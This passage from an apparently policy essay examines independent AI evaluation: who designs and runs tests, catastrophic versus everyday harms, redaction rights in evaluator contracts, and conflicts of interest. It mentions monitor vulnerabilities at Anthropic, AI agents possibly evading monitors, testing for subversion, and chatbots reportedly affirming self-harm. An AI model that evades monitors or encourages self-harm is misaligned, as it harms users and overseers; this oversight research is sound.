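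Earlier or more frequent access doesn't widen the range of risks an evaluator is asked to examine. An evaluator who checks a model for signs of subversion every week of training is no more likely to notice that it gives worse medical advice in Swahili.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An evaluator who proposes a subject may not control how it is tested. In 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute took part in a joint test of AI agents with its counterparts in other countries. Adan and colleagues report that Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated and annotated test material in Kiswahili, contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

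They use this case to distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. An evaluator with the most design authority also decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while one with less may only be able to add tasks or languages within somebody else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs.

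The two can come apart in several ways:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Contributes data or tasks to other people's tests | Kenya's institute |
| Dependent innovation | Designs tests but can't run or sustain them alone | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | Designs and runs tests, with limited resources | Lelapa AI |
| Execution without design | Runs tests that others designed | EU AI Office |

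Adan and colleagues applied this scheme to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to the ten institutes that took part in three joint exercises. In each joint exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Evaluators who had authority over the design of an evaluation but not over its infrastructure had at most partial independence.

That last finding is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if, among other things, it can keep testing across model releases without risking its access to infrastructure. An evaluator that borrows a company's computers will fail that condition however freely it designs its tests. The coding also involves judgement. The researchers count a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource and a company's credits as only partly so, though a foundation can also decline to renew its grant. And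 the study relies on documents, so the lack of any record of Kenya running a model doesn't show that it couldn't.

The Kenyan case shows that a country can influence what a joint test examines, but that this influence is fragile. Kenya had annotated other people's material in an earlier exercise. In the joint test it wrote its own tasks, which added Kenyan material on fraud and impersonation. But if the leading institutes lost interest in fraud next year, Kenya would need its own models and computers, or someone else's permission, to keep testing for it.

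The same distinction applies to wealthy evaluators. METR will set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run, so it has a lot of design authority, but OpenAI owns the run, the models and the records. A well-funded evaluator with excellent staff can therefore be in a position a little like Kenya's, at least for the parts of a company that nobody outside can reproduce.

### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

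Kalkar and colleagues argue that the whole field focuses too much on catastrophic risks. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license or designate to check AI systems against stated requirements. Most current plans, they say, would have IVOs examine the most advanced models for these risks. Much less work has gone into checking the systems that employers, schools and hospitals build with those models.

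American legislation largely bears them out. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits on catastrophic risk. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed IVOs to check every six months that large developers are mitigating such risks. California's new law is broader, but it only sets out how an organisation can become a state-approved IVO and doesn't require AI companies to use one. Connecticut has started a pilot in which up to five IVOs will assess AI systems against state standards.

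Kalkar and colleagues also think that testing a model by itself is often the wrong approach. The same model might draft emails for one firm and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside evaluation. To judge whether the screening is fair, an evaluator has to look at the employer's instructions, its data and how its managers use the scores, which they could not learn from working inside OpenAI.

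Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, which helped run Singapore's first red-teaming challenge and could expect more work if the field broadened. Apollo and SecureBio would benefit if it stayed narrow. These interests don't make either side's arguments worse, but few specialists are likely to think their own specialty gets too much attention.

There is a strong case for concentrating on catastrophic risks, because companies can correct many everyday failures after release, when users complain or journalists investigate, but they can't undo a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside assessors are especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, and in specialised or classified fields where the company may lack data or expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies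 start with at least three subjects: monitoring of AI agents used internally, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and alignment. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, are well placed to study these subjects because outsiders can't see them. Most people can discover everyday failures, such as ChatGPT giving poor tax advice, without that access.

Correction after release can come very late, though. The 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. If those claims are right, the companies learned about these failures from bereaved families. Some everyday harms may never surface. A job applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell that a model marked down everyone from the same neighbourhood.

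The argument from scarce experts is weaker than it looks. Few virologists can test an AI model well, and it would be foolish to have them check tax advice, but inviting a psychiatric nurse doesn't reduce the number of virologists available. The two do compete for the company's money, its staff's attention and the few weeks before a release. However, a company planning to spend billions on a model can relax those limits more easily than it can train virologists.

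A rough calculation with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that, without outside testing, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and that its poor handling of suicidal users will cause another 50. Suppose also that each outside team halves the remaining risk from the problem it works on.

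The first biology team would save 500 lives on average, the second 250, and the fifth about 31. A sixth would save about 16, while the first team to work on suicide risk would save 25. So the company should put its first five teams on biology and its sixth on suicide risk. If the chance of an attack is only 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 10 deaths, and the first three teams should all work on suicide risk.

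People who prioritize catastrophic risks and people who want more attention to everyday harm may disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can measure well. They should agree on more than they seem to, because having at least one team on each problem makes sense under a wide range of estimates. GPT-5 had five evaluators working on biology or chemistry. A sixth would probably have taught OpenAI less than a first independent evaluator of how the model treats people in distress.

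The AI Evaluator Forum takes roughly this view in its open letter, which calls on companies to embed several organisations, each with deep expertise, across a range of priority risks, and to let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company. More than 100 people signed it, including Chowdhury, staff from METR and SecureBio, and the chief executive of Transluce. They could agree partly because the letter doesn't specify which risks have priority.

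Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, rather than companies or evaluators, decide which risks are examined, by setting criteria such as how severe and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. This might not produce the balance Kalkar and colleagues want, since the lawmakers in Illinois and those behind the bill in Congress have so far chosen catastrophic risk.

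## Non-disclosure agreements and control over publication

The contract between a company and an outside evaluator determines how much of the evaluation's results the public will read. It usually includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what the evaluator may reveal, and it may also let the company edit or approve the report. These terms can protect real secrets, let the company withhold bad news, or do both at once.

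### What a contract can restrict

A company can restrict much more than the text of the final report. Public evidence supports some of the effects in this table, but others are only inferences.

| What the company restricts | Likely effect on the public record | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the work | Nobody asks what happened to the results | Secrecy documented, effect inferred |
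| Methods | Other researchers can't repeat the test | Inferred |
| Evidence | Readers get a conclusion they can't check | Documented at Anthropic |
| Conclusions | An unwelcome finding disappears | Approval rights documented, effect inferred |
| Timing | A warning comes too late to matter | Inferred |
| Talks with staff | Problems known only to employees go unreported | Limits documented, effect inferred |
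| Work for rival companies | Each company has fewer evaluators to choose from | Proposal documented, effect inferred |

Even the existence of an evaluation may be secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This sensibly guards against leaks, but if two METR teams saw the same odd behaviour in models from rival companies, neither might learn of the other's result. METR's risk report of early 2026 partly avoided this problem by drawing on private work with four companies, which backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

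Contracts aren't the only reason reports leave out details of their methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra, who worked on the report, says such reports can't be fully transparent because evaluators have limited capacity and have to negotiate redactions.

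Readers can learn less from a clean report when the company can block an evaluator's findings. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and that an evaluator would find it 80% of the time if it existed. If the evaluator publishes everything it finds, a report that doesn't mention the flaw should lower the reader's estimate to about 17%. If the company blocks half of such findings, the same report should lower it only to about 38%.

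Now suppose the company can still block findings, but the evaluator always announces when the company has done so. If a report mentions neither the flaw nor a blocked finding, the estimate falls back to 17%. The right to announce redactions is therefore very useful to readers, but less so if the company redacts something from every report for commercial reasons, because readers then can't tell which announcements matter.

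### How expected redactions change the search

An evaluator that expects redactions may look for different failures. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that it has time for only one of two investigations. If it studies a company's training records, it has a 40% chance of finding a serious problem, but only a 25% chance that the company would let it publish the finding. If it tests the finished model, it has a 20% chance of finding a problem and a 90% chance of being able to publish. The chance of a published finding is therefore 10% for the training records and 18% for the finished model.

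An evaluator that mainly wants to inform the public, or needs publications to attract donors and staff, should test the finished model, even though it would be half as likely to find a problem as it would be by studying the training records. An evaluator that mainly wants the company to fix problems should study the training records, because it can report anything it finds there to the company privately.

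This is an inference, and it would be hard to confirm because evaluators have little reason to record the questions they decided not to ask. But some current terms do create the incentive. For example, Transluce can't publish its results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so a Transluce researcher with a good idea for a test has a reason to try it on a released model first.

### What the companies promised and what they asked for

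In September 2026 Amodei said that companies should let outsiders publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for outside evaluators. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could take those secrets to rivals.

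One measure under discussion was having company employees observe the evaluators. This might stop a theft, but an engineer will probably be less frank about a failed safeguard if a colleague is listening.

The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because so few organisations are qualified, exclusive contracts would leave every company with fewer evaluators to choose from and prevent evaluators from comparing companies directly. METR later appeared on both companies' lists, so any ban apparently didn't cover whole organisations, though it may still cover individual employees.

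*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

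Anthropic said the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work.

The account of the negotiations comes from anonymous sources, but these replies confirm part of it. Anthropic's reply is also hard to reconcile with METR's 20 October review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic still held a veto over that review, though it didn't use it.

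The rule for newcomers is the most worrying one for anyone who wants a wider range of evaluators. Anthropic has reason to check a new evaluator's drafts, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand what it sees. But newcomers are also more likely to look for failures that METR and similar organisations don't look for, and Anthropic has the most power over what they publish. Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on a draft, without the right to approve it.

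### Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI

The terms Apollo Research accepted in November are much closer to the September promises. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what OpenAI's training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will explain its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

The terms Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The word "simply" will matter because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. For example, a record showing that OpenAI trained a model for a month with a broken monitor would embarrass the company and also contain details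 of how it trains models.

The terms on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can include it in the report, where it will carry more weight than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs. If Apollo can't get the logs, it can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to attest to a claim and how this affects the report's conclusions.

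This rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken, particularly about other teams' work, and a published rumour could unfairly damage the company. But it works better for some facts than for others. A monitor usually leaves logs, whereas a manager who tells a team not to run a test may leave no record. Apollo is therefore more likely to be able to publish failures in OpenAI's systems than failures in OpenAI's judgement. Apollo has proposed reviewing developers' decisions during training, and this rule could make such a review harder to publish.

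The rule could also discourage employees from talking. OpenAI has to see a statement before attesting to it, so if only three employees knew about a problem, any of them might reasonably expect the company to work out who mentioned it. Apollo's work has just begun, so nobody knows yet how often OpenAI will request redactions or refuse to attest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A finished assessment gives better evidence of what redactions do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees, who were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied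 internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, in line with the transparency approach METR had published on 14 October.

METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, so METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

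Readers did get a good deal of evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR said this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

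METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

An outsider can check the argument about the index and disagree with it, but can't check the redacted evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to combine them. Another competent team might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is an alarming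 claim to have to take on trust.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She wrote that publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's November assessment falls well short of that standard on the most important evidence, though METR was open about this.

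The redactions don't seem to have removed unwelcome conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report describe the speed-up. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

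In a separate review published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, yet this criticism appeared in bold near the top. The criticism is a better test of Anthropic's restraint than the finding about speed, which investors might take as good news.

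That verdict came 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Anthropic's control over the text can't explain much of the delay, because METR published both documents a week after its work at Anthropic ended. The rest of the delay came from when Anthropic wrote its report and when METR did its work.

The finding also reached a general audience the same day through *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News. The redactions are known to have left the public with METR's conclusions but without most of the best evidence for them. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the redacted passages also contained something worse.

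### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees as well as documents. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over contacts with outsiders. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers allegedly shared confidential information with a "third-party AI safety organization".

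OpenAI said three safety researchers it fired had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Its 9 October statement said that an internal investigation had confirmed the violations and that the case involved a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

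Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers' jobs may have included helping evaluators, and they may still have passed on something that OpenAI hadn't cleared. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what the information was, and OpenAI considers it confidential.

The dismissals probably made other employees more cautious with outside evaluators, regardless of who was right. They came a few weeks after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access and a few weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements with them. An engineer who isn't sure whether they may share a particular fact with an evaluator now has good reason to keep quiet. This is an inference, since no one has published a survey of OpenAI's staff on the subject. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving employees a written list of what they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

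### Testers without a contract

Uninvited testers don't sign an evaluation contract, so the company can't edit their reports. But they have to accept the company's terms of service to use a model through its website. If the terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, a researcher who tests a jailbreak violates the terms just as a criminal would. The company can suspend the researcher's account and, in the worst case, could sue.

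In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such terms, and the way companies enforced them, discouraged good-faith research. Some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or take legal action against them for testing a model or publishing the results. The paper called on companies to protect public-interest safety research from both. It argued that the companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute because they represented too few communities, had too little funding and weren't independent of the companies' interests.

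Uninvited testers can examine everyday failures fairly safely, but they need permission for much of the work on dangerous abilities. A researcher who asks a chatbot 500 questions about nerve agents looks like a terrorist and may lose the account halfway through the study, while 500 questions about tax would raise little suspicion. A suspended tester also can't check whether the company has fixed the problem.

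Some of this has changed since 2024. OpenAI's safety bounty now invites anyone to test for certain weaknesses. But it excludes jailbreaks, and Fable 5's filters blocked red teaming by people Anthropic hadn't approved. Safe harbours (promises not to punish good-faith testers) have become more common, but they help only if they cover the test being run.

Testers can avoid this problem with models whose weights anyone can download, because they can run these models on their own computers and have no account to lose. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 public evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern DeepSeek or Qwen, two Chinese families of downloadable models. METR may have had other reasons for choosing these models, and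 it says it sometimes evaluates models independently after release. Still, the list is consistent with the idea that testers can most easily work without a company's permission when the company can't cut off their access to the model.

### Which limits protect a real secret

AI companies have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. We can test whether a limit on publication protects such a secret by asking whether the company would remove the same detail from a flattering report.

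Training methods and figures for computing power pass this test, because a rival could use them whether the report praised Anthropic or criticised it. In METR's assessment there was another reason for caution. Details of how AI speeds up research might help other companies speed up theirs, which many people who worry about AI risk want to avoid.

Cotra points out that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing detailed information with competitors in private is legally and socially difficult. If Anthropic found a better way to monitor its AI agents and treated it as a trade secret, OpenAI would have more trouble copying it, which might be good for Anthropic's business but would be bad for everyone else.

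Security concerns justify keeping a vulnerability secret for a limited time. According to GovAI, in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Publishing them immediately would have helped attackers, and perhaps AI agents trying to avoid the monitors. Once a company has fixed a vulnerability, it has much less reason to hide it. A contract could set a date after which the evaluator may describe the vulnerability, instead of leaving the decision to the company.

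Staff privacy justifies removing names and identifying details, but it rarely justifies removing the facts themselves. OpenAI's attestation rule protects the company from false claims but does little to protect the employee's privacy.

A company that fears evaluators will carry secrets to a rival needs to control people and files more than reports. GovAI lists measures such as vetting staff, keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and requiring a cooling-off period. Restrictions on files should do the public little harm, because an evaluator can still examine everything on site. A long cooling-off period would do more harm if it kept one of the few qualified people from working at another company.

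Some concerns are unrelated to secrets. GovAI notes that developers may worry about evaluators uncovering improprieties that create reputational or legal risks. Reuters reports that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. At that valuation, a finding that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion. The worry is understandable, but these are the findings the public most needs outside evaluators to publish.

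None of a company's legitimate reasons for reviewing a report requires a right to approve the whole report. The company can protect its secrets by objecting to particular passages, and it can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft. GovAI recommends giving the company only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions affect the conclusions. As written, Apollo's terms with OpenAI come close to this.

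Disputes will be difficult when evidence is both a real secret and important for judging risk. An unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. Letting someone independent see the disputed passages would help. METR has done something similar with Anthropic's own reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version that included five passages missing from the public one. But when a company redacts METR's report, no second evaluator checks whether the cuts were necessary.

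## Payment, repeat access and future jobs

An evaluator that is free to publish everything may still go easy on a company it depends on. The company may pay its fee, decide whether to invite it back, do other business with it or offer its staff jobs. This dependence can bias findings even if nobody lies, because evaluating an AI model involves many judgements that could reasonably go either way.

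Suppose an evaluator scores 200 replies from a model, of which 20 are clearly harmful and 30 are borderline. A strict evaluator who counts 20 of the borderline replies as harmful reports a rate of 20%, while a lenient one who counts 10 reports 15%. If the company has promised to add safeguards when the rate exceeds 17%, the choice of evaluator decides whether it has to add them, even though both evaluators could defend every score.

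### What each kind of dependence predicts

An evaluator paid the same fee whatever it finds has little reason to flatter the company, but it does have a reason to save effort. An evaluator that charges $200,000 for a report keeps more of the money if the work takes four weeks instead of eight. If fees were the main problem, we would expect evaluators to miss failures that take a long time to find, rather than excuse the ones they found.

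The hope of another invitation probably affects mostly borderline findings. Suppose a company invites an evaluator back each year with a probability of 90%, and never again after skipping a year. The evaluator can then expect nine more years of work on average. If one harsh report annoys the company slightly and lowers the chance of next year's invitation to 80%, the evaluator can expect only eight. Losing a year of work from one client matters little to an accounting firm with thousands of clients, but an AI evaluator has few possible clients because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. We expect this bias to be weakest when both sides know that an evaluation is the last.

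An evaluator that tests for free could still be biased if it does other business with the company. The bias would probably grow with the value of that business and favour the company over rivals that buy nothing from the evaluator.

The prospect of a future job affects individuals more than organisations. A researcher who hopes to join the company may soften a criticism that a colleague would state plainly. But an impressive discovery can also help a researcher get hired, so ambition might make some researchers search harder.

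### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that accountants who favour their clients mostly don't realise it, a process they call "moral seduction". An auditor usually faces a series of small, unclear questions from a client she likes, and finds the arguments for the client's preferred answer a little more convincing each time. She seldom has to choose between honesty and a bribe. Their theory draws on earlier psychological research rather than a new experiment.

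Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) describe more direct evidence in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. They asked 139 professional auditors to judge the accounting in five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that a different company had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. The auditors had no real client to lose, so imagined loyalty was enough to change their judgement.

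They also argue that people will endorse somebody else's biased judgement more readily than they would make the same judgement themselves. If so, an evaluator who reviews a company's own risk report is more prone to bias than one who has to reach a conclusion from scratch. METR reviews Anthropic's reports in this way, though it did disagree with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold.

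Punishing dishonest auditors won't correct a bias they don't know they have. Making them less dependent on the client might.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it has required heavily polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and send the results to the state regulator.

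The system's safeguards required auditors to be certified, limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which in most cases wouldn't have covered the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

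Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half of these for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
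2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

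Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories that had kept the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
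| Soot and dust readings that re-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how these firms behaved, rather than just replacing bad auditors with good ones.

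About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system also had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those in the old system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of closure because the regulator reserved that penalty for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

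Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of paying auditors from a central fund from the effects of the rest of the reform, though people sometimes cite their experiment as proof that auditors should be paid this way. Every factory in the reformed group got all four parts of the reform, but the accuracy bonus began a year late. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though something else might have changed at the same time.

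There is also weak evidence that the re-checks helped. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they started to expect re-checks there too. Higher pay probably didn't work by itself, since firms working under both systems had the extra money either way and still reported differently under each.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when some readings are re-checked. If nobody re-checks the readings, even a well-paid auditor can skip the measurements and keep the money they would have cost.

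Auditors in Gujarat often fabricated data, which is much worse than unconscious bias. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that better incentives reduce cheating than that they correct honest people's judgement.

### Credit ratings, drug trials and job changes

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines how one agency's ratings changed when it began charging borrowers instead of investors. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit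 quality.

Another study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the prediction about repeat work better than the one about fees, because an agency that cared only about the current fee would have no reason to favour its larger customers.

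In medicine, the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared studies funded by drug and device makers with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to find the same.

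The sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding who received the treatment. Some of the difference in results may come from decisions these checks don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor. Companies may also fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

An AI evaluator often gets its questions from the company, so its results could have the same problem as those of a well-run trial with a weak competitor. The review's findings about side effects are the closest parallel to AI safety, but they were inconclusive. They came from only four papers, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

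*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit rating analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved, but had not inflated the ratings of other companies they covered.

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly behaved differently from the credit analysts. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that the prospect of a private job seemed to make them tougher, although it found some evidence of the opposite in Washington. These lawyers often move to law firms, which want people who are good at fighting cases, whereas the credit analysts joined the companies they had been judging. An AI evaluator who moves to Anthropic or OpenAI is in much the same position as the analysts, though a safety team may value a talent for finding flaws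 more than a finance department would.

### Reputation and rotation

Concern for their reputation should restrain evaluators, since a report from an evaluator known to flatter its clients is of little use. Duflo and colleagues think this works best in markets with few auditors, and they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But concern for reputation didn't prevent widespread false reporting there. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, also had a reputation to protect, but it approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts and collapsed in 2002.

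Whether a reputation for strictness helps an evaluator depends on why the client wants the report. Factories in Gujarat needed a document to satisfy the regulator, so a lenient auditor suited them. An AI company that volunteers for outside evaluation is usually trying to convince sceptics, so it needs an evaluator known to be strict. This incentive may weaken when Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028, because a company that only needs to comply with the law may prefer the least demanding qualified auditor.

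Making companies change evaluators regularly would limit how close the two became. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a factory, but they still wanted the next factory to see them as lenient. Changing evaluators also loses what they have learned about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn a client's books.

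An AI company's systems are hard to learn, which gives returning evaluators an advantage. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how AI was speeding up the company's research, and a newcomer might have spent much of that time finding the data. However, factory auditors recorded slightly fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before. Nobody has measured which effect matters more for AI evaluators.

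### How AI companies and evaluators handle money

In November 2025, OpenAI said it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it. Payment can be money or credits for using its models, and it never depends on the results. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

The public can't easily tell how much OpenAI pays its outside evaluators. Excerpts from its contracts with them treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. Readers usually can't tell whether an evaluator gets 2% of its income from OpenAI or half, although an evaluator that gets only 2% is much freer.

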